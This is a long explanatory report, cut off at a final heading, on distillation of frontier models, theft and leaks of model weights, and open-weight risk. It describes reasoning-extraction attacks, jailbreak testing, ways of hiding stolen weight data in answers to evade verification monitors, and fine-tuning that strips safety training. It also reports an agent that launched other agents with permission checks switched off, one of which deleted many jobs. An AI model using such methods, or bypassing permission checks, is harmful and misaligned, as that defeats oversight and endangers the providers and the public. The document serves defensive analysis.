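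Lambert wrote this in February, before Anthropic reported Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. Under his assumptions about length, those exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, far more than he had considered, though a distiller discards much of what it collects. Anthropic also found significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had taken. Both are reasons to think the benefit is larger than Lambert's account suggests.

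The best evidence that distillation contributes something important may be what happened when American companies made it harder. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the new defences had slowed Moonshot's work. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and one person familiar with the matter partly blamed the same defences. Losing some distillation should not delay a flagship model unless distillation was important to building it. But the reports rely on unnamed sources, and new US limits on renting chips abroad also threatened the companies' schedules.

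Distillation has therefore probably helped Chinese companies considerably, especially with coding and long tasks that require tools. The published evidence does not show that it is the main reason for their progress. Testing that claim would require comparing models trained with and without the copied answers, using the same chips, engineers and other data.

The interests of those making these claims also matter. Anthropic supports US export controls on chips and argues that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are. Lambert uses synthetic data to build open models, and would be worse off if providers heavily restricted its use.

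### Whether safeguards carry over

A student model learns from the examples its developer chooses. A developer who wants better coding asks the teacher few questions about weapons and throws away refusals, since they contain no useful answer. The student may then become more capable without learning when to refuse. The teacher's classifiers, account checks and monitoring don't carry over, because they are separate systems on the provider's servers.

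Anthropic found that distillation can give a student model dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. It attributes this to the student learning general reasoning, which improves its performance on almost every task. If so, a provider can't prevent the problem just by blocking answers on dangerous subjects.

Distillation doesn't force anyone to release an unsafe model, however. A distiller could keep the teacher's refusals in the training data, write new ones and build its own classifiers. But Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that companies have released distilled models without safeguards in proportion to their abilities. When such a company also publishes the weights, the distilled model becomes a freely available alternative to the original, which makes the original's safeguards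 less useful.

Safeguards against misuse can also hinder distillation. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills by giving Fable security puzzles. Fable's safeguards interfered so much that Zhipu gave up on it and collected answers from another American company's leading model, using the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Zhipu's employees chose these two models because they judged their safeguards to be weaker.

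### Finding the pattern

Distillation is detectable mostly from the pattern of requests. In Anthropic's example, a single prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill, suggest that someone is building a training set. Shared payment methods and identical timing are further clues. During its distillation campaign, MiniMax also revealed itself by moving nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

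Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, because a reseller can replace a single banned account immediately. Its classifiers also look for attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reported that by October Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack starting. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning get tighter usage limits and, since September 24, are charged for requests the classifiers block. The classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, and honest customers pay for those too.

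Account checks work at an earlier stage. Anthropic has tightened verification for student accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, all routes that distillers had often used to open false accounts. It can also require identification from a user who appears to be reselling Claude or working from a country it doesn't serve. These checks make large networks of accounts more expensive to run, but they take honest users some time and reduce their privacy. They don't catch someone using a customer's stolen API key, or a laboratory that buys finished conversations.

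### Protecting the reasoning

Providers can also give distillers less to copy. Claude shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full version. A program that holds a long conversation with Claude has to send the earlier reasoning back with each new request, so the full version travels in encrypted form. Distillers found they could sometimes get Claude to reveal this reasoning by changing the conversation around it. One laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

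In response, Anthropic checks that the earlier conversation is still the one that produced the reasoning, as its *Preserved thinking* explains. If someone has changed the conversation, the API returns an error. This check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts opened since August 31, 2026 on several slightly older models. On its newest models, Anthropic also prevents unrelated accounts from reading the encrypted reasoning, so a banned distiller can't just continue saved conversations from a new account.

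The change also affects honest developers who edit conversations, for example to shorten old messages or add a tool halfway through a task. They have to update their software or let the API drop the earlier reasoning, which can raise their bill by making Claude write considerably more tokens. Researchers also lose information when providers hide a model's reasoning. Lambert recalls that important early work on reasoning used the chains of thought that Gemini displayed before Google hid them, probably for fear of distillation. Outside testers lose the same information unless the provider gives them special access.

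A more troubling defence is to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. The three US agencies recommended subtly altering the output while informing legitimate researchers. However, a provider can inform only those it recognises. A distiller who doesn't notice would train on bad data, which could do more damage than a ban. But The Next Web points out that an ordinary customer who triggers the system by mistake would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

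Hidden restrictions had already proved unpopular in June, when Anthropic apologised for Fable's secret limits on AI development work. Fortune reported that Lambert had told followers the policy made Anthropic look "anti-science". In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the decision to make the limits visible but wanted Anthropic to drop them altogether.

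### Distillers change teachers

On October 12, Anthropic announced that early evidence showed distillers were getting 90% to 99% less data from Claude than before, measured in reasoning tokens. Even a 90% drop is large, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. Distillers who use a new method or buy conversations from a reseller might not appear in the figure.

Anthropic also says that it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who had been paying for trillions of tokens. It acknowledges that a company that does nothing keeps these customers and avoids the cost of building defences. This gives companies a reason not to act, which is a problem when distillers can choose among several models to copy.

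In late November, Reuters reported that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. A few days later, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* described Chinese developers rushing to extract abilities from the latest Gemini models. AIAIAI.FYI's summary of that reporting, *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026), says Google DeepMind is banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures. All these accounts rely on unnamed people, but they are consistent with one another and with Zhipu's earlier retreat from Fable.

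Anthropic's figure of 90% to 99% is therefore the reduction in what distillers take from Claude, and the reduction in copying across the industry must be smaller. The defences may still delay distillers, who have to find new ways to get access and adapt their training to a different teacher model. The defences would work better if the leading providers introduced them at about the same time.

### Shared intelligence and government policy

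Sharing information makes it easier for AI companies to stop this copying. A network that Anthropic bans may be sending requests to Google the next day, and Google can react faster if it knows which addresses and payment methods to look for. Anthropic passes such details to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. The US agencies also called for the government, private industry and allied countries to share information.

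In April 2026, the heads of federal agencies received a memo, NSTM-4, from Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he told them mostly China-based groups were copying American models on an industrial scale. ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes his description of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and of jailbreaks that expose proprietary information.

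In July, US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. After the September advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for covert campaigns that amount to such theft, according to Egypt Independent, and China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to hold back its AI models.

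It isn't clear which kinds of copying are legitimate. Distillation is not illegal in itself, as Reuters notes, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. Opening accounts with stolen credit cards is a crime whatever the purpose, so governments have a firmer basis for acting against the fraud than against the training. It is also awkward for American AI companies to complain of copying, because authors, artists and publishers are suing them for training on protected work without permission.

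Lambert doubts that anyone can stop distillation while a model remains available through an API. A provider could offer its best model only inside its own products, where copying is harder, but it would lose the outside developers who build on the API. Narrower access seems to help. By September, Anthropic had detected distillation campaigns only on models that anyone in a supported country could buy, and none on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which were not open to the public.

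## Theft and leaks of model weights

As providers make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. Anthropic acknowledged this in its August 2026 risk report, according to a security blogger's review of it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Theft also gives the attacker the model itself rather than the imitation that distillation produces.

### What a thief gains

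A provider can still do a lot about misuse while the weights stay on its own servers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, in April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They had used Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but this would not have stopped the contractors from using the model if they had copied the weights.

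A thief also escapes the provider's classifiers and monitoring, and can train away the model's refusals. They can test thousands of jailbreaks on the stolen copy in private, without risking an account ban, and then use the successful ones on the provider's public service.

Stealing a model saves most of the cost of making one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Besides the weights, a thief would need to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but might be able to infer it from the weights.

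Criminals with a stolen model would have to rent powerful machines to run it, and their copy would fall behind as the provider released better models. This limits the damage somewhat. These obstacles are small for a government, which might keep the theft secret for as long as the model was useful.

### Which kinds of access put the weights at risk

Chatbot users never receive any part of the model's weights file. RAND's researchers list one way to attack through the chat window, using a prompt that exploits a flaw in the surrounding software and makes the server run the attacker's code. But an attacker needs only one account to try this, so adding another hundred million users barely increases the risk.

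They do add to the risk indirectly, because the provider needs more servers to answer them, and every group of servers that runs the model holds a copy of the weights. Each new data centre also has its own guards, technicians and equipment suppliers. In its August report, Anthropic says weights are becoming harder to protect partly because of this growth, which is spread across companies whose security varies. In October, the company added the physical security of data centres to the goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* because it is building more of its own.

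Installing a model on a customer's premises further increases the risk of theft because people outside the provider control the building and the machines. A bank might want this to keep its records in-house, but the provider would depend on the bank's locks, administrators and software updates to protect the weights.

Inside the company, the risk depends on who can read the weights rather than on total headcount. Some specialists interviewed for the RAND study insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

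Counting the people with access may no longer be enough, because staff now delegate work to AI agents. Anthropic's August report describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. No monitoring covered these agents, so Anthropic found out only because of the damage. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake, and nobody stole anything, but an agent that copied a file might have gone unnoticed.

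### Leaks by approved recipients

Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted the files online for anyone to download. RAND's researchers cite this as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, and say a leak at the French company Mistral in January 2024 was arguably another. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had early access.

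Meta and Mistral had given out complete copies of their models, so nobody had to break in to get the weights. Vetting makes each recipient less likely to leak a model, but the chance that at least one of them will leak it grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each of 1,000 approved researchers independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, through malice or carelessness. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A hidden mark in each copy could help the developer find out who was responsible, but the developer could not get the weights back.

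### Attackers, routes and security levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. They divided attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and for each class defined a security level that should probably stop it. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
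|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Two-step login, records of who used sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, tests by outside specialists |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, restricted ways of using the weights, two independent layers of security |
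| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The study also lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups:

- running unauthorised code, often through a software flaw
- stealing or guessing passwords and other credentials
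- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for instance by finding a forgotten copy with weaker protection
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation
- reaching isolated networks, tapping lines or reading signals that equipment gives off
- entering buildings or tampering with equipment
- attacking suppliers
- bribing, blackmailing or planting employees

A company can't make up for a weakness in one group by being strong in another. For example, even the best software won't stop a technician who accepts a bribe. Some attack methods are also cheaper than many security experts realise. A $180 USB cable, for instance, gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

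The specialists rated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. Eight methods are probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A company can therefore be well protected against crime and still be vulnerable to espionage by states.

The lower levels are a more reliable guide than the upper ones because the specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the strongest states. The study judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

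### How well the companies are protected

Anthropic's own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The August report puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. ASL-3 therefore differs from RAND's SL3, which is supposed to cover insiders too.

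The report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and a list of the programs allowed to run, with all others blocked. The public version withholds caveats on six of the ten, without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the controls work, though withholding the caveats may be sensible because they could guide an attacker.

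OpenAI has committed in its Preparedness Framework to extra security for any model that reaches its "Critical" level of danger, even if it never releases the model. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* supports the principle but describes the details as vague or missing. It places the leading companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic also has some SL4 measures, though it limits outgoing data through network settings, while SL4 requires hardware limits. In a talk published by FAR.AI as *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were just completing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

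On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. One summary, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Another, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), places both below SL3. The difference matters because a company below SL3 may not reliably stop even a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee.

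These ratings come from unnamed people and from outsiders without full access, but they agree with each other and with Anthropic's admission about states. A company has little apparent reason to understate its security to the public. The leading companies probably could not stop a capable state that was determined to steal their weights.

If a state had already stolen a model's weights, the public might not know, so the absence of known thefts is weak evidence that weights are well protected. Nevo and colleagues note that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and national security specialists told them that the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states never become public.

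### Two security failures in October 2026

In October, the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to break into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents reached information in sales, human resources and IT systems, including meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal messages. Anthropic said that they did not reach weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day (AiSeek, 2026, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*). Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Cathedral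 replied that it had followed research standards.

Anthropic's account suggests that it keeps its office systems well separated from its models. It doesn't show how well the defences around the weights would hold up against an intruder who got into the office systems and kept going. Messages and meeting notes can help such an intruder make a convincing false request, because they may reveal who works with the weights, what they are working on and whom they would trust.

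TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a recording device in one of its San Francisco offices around September 30. Authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9. They allege that the engineer hid the device to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights.

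If the allegation is true, the target was knowledge, which is much harder to protect than weights. An engineer can explain a better training method in ten minutes, and a spy can memorize it. Securing the weights would not have prevented the alleged theft. The case also shows why specialists worry so much about insiders, who already have access to the building and computer systems and a legitimate reason to be there.

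### Moving a terabyte unnoticed

Weights have one advantage over secrets that fit in a conversation, which is that the file is enormous. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte (TB), or a million megabytes (MB). The time a thief needs to copy it depends on the speed of the connection:

1 TB ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

1 TB ÷ 1 MB per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

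A limit on outgoing data can therefore make a theft take more than a week when it would otherwise be over before anyone reacts. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls such limits one of the simplest and most effective defences, and credits a 2024 proposal by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

A limit on total outgoing traffic can't by itself separate theft from normal use, because a popular service sends out so much data. A billion answers a day at 2 kilobytes each add up to 2 TB, twice the size of the model. The provider can't set the limit for the whole service below the 23 MB per second that these answers need on average. A thief who took over all of that capacity could copy the weights in half a day. To stay hidden, a thief could instead add just 1% to the normal traffic, which varies by more than that from day to day, and finish in 50 days.

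Limits on individual machines work better. Suppose 1,000 servers share the billion answers equally, so that each normally sends 2 gigabytes a day. An intruder who controlled one server and doubled its output would need 500 days to copy the model. With 50 servers, the intruder would need only ten days, so the provider also has to stop intruders from spreading between machines. A thief who could compress the weights to a tenth of their size would cut the 500 days to 50, but the provider can set a lower limit if it compresses the answers before sending them.

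Nevo and colleagues reported a "heated debate" among their specialists about such limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would cause little disruption, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would seriously disrupt legitimate work. The arithmetic suggests that both views can be right, depending on where a company puts the limit. A machine that stores an unreleased model and serves only a few researchers can operate with a very low limit.

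A provider can also check the data leaving its servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every message leaving a server match a request that came in. An intruder then can't simply send the weights to an outside address, and has to hide pieces of them in answers to accounts the intruder controls.

Inference verification looks for stolen data hidden in a model's answers. The provider repeats some requests on a trusted machine, using the same weights and random numbers, and compares the answers. Changes made to carry stolen data show up as differences. But chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so even unaltered answers don't always match exactly, and a careful thief can hide data among these differences.

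*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a method of this kind on four models. The method quickly caught attackers who didn't know the random numbers. Some who did know them went undetected for 250 answers by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. At 0.03 bits per token and about 500 tokens per answer, even an attacker who controlled all billion daily answers would need almost 18 months to send out a terabyte, leaving the provider plenty of time to notice. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 17 answers, and that key could be all a thief needs to decrypt a copy of the weights obtained elsewhere.

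Anthropic reported in October that it had built a prototype that checks whether answers on its live service come from the right weights. While building it, the company began digitally signing all its internal traffic, and the signatures have already exposed one rare and harmless fault.

### Keeping people and machines away from the file

Traffic limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive, so companies also have to restrict which people and systems can reach the weights. The first step is to reduce the number of copies, because a thief who finds a forgotten copy on a test server can avoid the protection around all the others. A company that keeps the weights on a few known systems can also watch those systems closely.

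Most employees who work with a model don't need to read the file containing its weights. A researcher who wants to measure how a model answers 10,000 questions can send them through an internal program that returns only the answers. Someone who steals that researcher's password can then use the model but can't get the weights. People can lose the right to copy the weights and keep most of their ability to work with them, which is the best reply to the specialists who feared that cutting access would slow research.

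A company can require two people to approve each of the few tasks that need direct access to the weights. A bribed engineer then needs an accomplice, and a hacker needs two stolen identities. The rule works only if people check what they approve, and a colleague who approves twenty routine requests a day may well approve another without reading it.

Hardware can protect weights even from the people who run the machines. In confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted in storage and in transit, and the chip decrypts them only inside a protected area that the machine's administrator can't read. The chip has to prove that it is running approved software before it receives the decryption key. This would be particularly useful at cloud companies and on customers' premises, where the provider doesn't choose the administrators. The specialists in the RAND study overwhelmingly agreed that confidential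 computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024. It doesn't help if the approved software has a flaw or if an attacker finds a way into the chip.

The strictest measure is to keep the weights on a network with no outside connection. SL5 calls for this wherever the model isn't serving customers. Engineers could no longer download software from the internet or work from home, and repairs would take longer. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to find out how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had put less effort into physically guarding the prototypes. Its policy describes goals like these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", so it could still decide that the drawbacks are too great.

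To limit disruption, *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that companies first apply strict isolation to the models they use only internally. These include the strongest unreleased models and versions without safeguards, which a thief could misuse without having to train away refusals. Because internal models have few users, isolating them would disrupt less work than isolating a public chatbot, and companies could learn from the experience before extending the protection to other models. The essay proposes making this protection good enough to stop the standard operations of leading state hackers, which would mean reaching SL4.

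## Publishing the weights

Some companies choose to publish their models' weights, which others work hard to guard. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Amazon have published the weights of large models. Google and OpenAI have too, but they keep their strongest models closed. Publication is the only form of access that a company can't withdraw. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights in August 2025 and people were soon downloading them more than 3 million times a month.

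### What changes when anyone can download a model

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that set open-weight models apart from closed ones. Each has a good and a bad side.

| Property | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Broader access | Small firms and universities get a model they could never afford to train | So do people whom a provider would have turned away |
| Easier customisation | Users can adapt the model to their own language, records or trade | Users can train away its refusals |
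| Local use | Confidential data stays on the user's own machines | Nobody else sees a harmful request or can refuse it |
| No recall | A company can't withdraw a model that others depend on | A model that proves dangerous stays in circulation |
| No monitoring by the developer | Users keep their privacy | The developer doesn't learn how people misuse the model |

Local use is mainly a benefit, and the developer's inability to recall the model or monitor its use is mainly a risk. Broader access and customisation are each about as much a benefit as a risk. But the inability to recall a model also helps scientists, because companies regularly retire closed models, and nobody can then repeat experiments that used them. Monitoring is also sometimes possible. Many people run open models on specialised hosting services, which know what model each customer is using. A developer could work with these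 services to look for misuse, though this would miss anyone who runs the model on their own computer.

Some of the misuse is well documented. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People have also shared thousands of text models that they altered specifically to disable safeguards. The number of these text models shows strong demand for unrestricted models but not how much harm they do, since some users may want them for legitimate purposes such as writing fiction.

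### Why safeguards come off

Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the provider's classifiers and account checks, so only the safeguards trained into the weights remain. Developers usually add these near the end of training, after the model has learned from trillions of words of text. Training a model to refuse mostly changes when it uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place, and a little more training can undo the change. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that likens the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" over abilities that survive underneath.

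In each training step, the model processes a small batch of examples and its weights change slightly. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps have repeatedly undone standard safety training, as well as "unlearning" methods meant to erase dangerous knowledge. Developers of more resistant methods often say their models withstand training on thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of model, the best ones withstand several hundred steps. Even several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

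Fine-tuning on harmless data can have the same effect, as it can on a provider's own service. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned protected models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, one of the leading protections against dangerous biology answers quickly stopped working.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no hidden knowledge to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". About 8.4% of the documents in the main training data contained at least two of these terms, and the strictest version of the filter discarded them all. In a milder version, used only for the last part of training, a small classifier checked the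 flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. After 10,000 steps, the models still did poorly on questions about hazardous biology. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as the best methods that developers apply later, and it caused no measurable loss in performance on unrelated subjects.

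Good multiple-choice scores can be misleading. The researchers found that always picking the longest answer got 46% of the original biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The remaining questions still test harmless facts related to weapons, not the ability to help someone build one.

The researchers stopped the attack after 10,000 steps. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 an hour per chip. An attacker with more money and training text could continue for much longer.

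Filtering also failed when the researchers gave a filtered model a scientific abstract containing the answer. The model answered well, and this weakness matters more as models gain search tools. Someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model, so the uplift may be small, but a beginner might not understand the paper. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous topics scramble its internal calculations, stopped the model from using the abstract. But the researchers defeated every defence they tested by combining further training with a supplied abstract. They also tried teaching the models false biology to lower their scores on the hazardous questions, but this often raised the scores.

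The models in these experiments were far smaller than frontier models, so it is unclear how well the results carry over. OpenAI tried something weaker with gpt-oss, cutting several sources of biology text by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut. They found little difference in biology, perhaps because a model can still learn most of a subject from half as much text.

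Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science, and less well against toxic language or very narrow topics. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because the knowledge that helps an attacker exploit a flaw also helps a programmer fix it. Removing a whole field also has drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues checked that their models still understood school and college biology, but they left virology and medical genomics out of that check because these overlapped too much with the filtered material. A virologist would probably find such a model much less useful.

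### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers try to make a finished model hard to alter. In one common approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack during training and adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. Casper and colleagues point out that each method trains models against only a narrow set of attacks, while a real attacker can choose from many. Models that withstand repeated attacks tend to lose general knowledge and write less fluently, which gives developers little reason to use these methods.

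Researchers have tested these methods against different attacks and measured success differently, so it is hard to say which is best. To address this, *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests and compares 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, under nine kinds of tampering. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear whether anyone can make a model resistant enough to deter a serious attacker.

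### Testing the worst version

If users can remove the safeguards, a developer needs to know what the model could do without them. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it to do as well as possible on biology tasks, for which it had a web browser, and in hacking competitions.

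They compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI then published the weights.

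This is a much better test than counting how often the published version refuses, since an attacker's version won't refuse. The comparison with other open models was, if anything, unfair to gpt-oss, because OpenAI gave only its own model the extra training. But a model below "High" is not necessarily harmless. For example, o3 had beaten most expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions. The test also measures only what an attacker could do with the methods of August 2025, and the weights will still be available when better methods arrive. Casper and colleagues note that small amounts of extra training and longer reasoning have already brought out abilities well beyond those advertised for a model.

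Few developers report doing anything similar. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded families of open models from January to October 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported testing a tampered version, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training or releasing a model in stages. Some may have taken these measures without reporting them.

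### How far open models trail closed ones

The usual way to measure the gap between open and closed models is to take an open model's score on a set of tests and find the date when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for December 3, 2026. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 93 days before December 3. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap depends on the date of measurement. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

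Averaging over many days avoids this problem. The research group Epoch AI took the best open model on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and looked for the latest date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months, or six months if the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

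The true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on the public tests but eight to ten on the private ones. These measurements also leave out closed models that companies have not released.

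The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 narrow hacking tasks. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the strongest closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In 2025, AISI had found gaps of six to ten months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) used different tests and placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Open models are probably about half a year behind in hacking, but the two studies are too different to show whether the gap is now growing or shrinking.

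### What a restriction on a closed model buys

If a company limits a new hacking ability to approved customers and open models are six months behind, criminals who can't get approval can expect to download something comparable about six months later. The restriction only delays their access. In June 2026, an official at AISI put the lag at five to seven months, and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that open models could soon have hacking abilities like those of Mythos. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, so a lag of that length would end between September and November. The delay could be longer, because a restricted model may be well ahead of the public models used to measure the lag.

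The delay applies to each new level of ability, so defenders can keep a roughly constant head start as long as the lag persists. How much this helps depends on how long their preparations take. A software company can fix a flaw within days, and most of its customers can install the fix within months, but building up a supply of vaccines can take years. A half-year head start is therefore more useful against hacking than against an epidemic. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare.

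The delay would be longer if open developers also held back, but all the capable ones would have to do so. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that DeepSeek updated its open R1 model the same month, and that by July R1 was scoring higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure danger, so R1 was not necessarily as hazardous, but anyone could download a model with general ability comparable to the one Anthropic was restricting. Making distillation harder may also lengthen the delay, since some open developers have relied on copying closed models.

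### The arguments for openness and for limits

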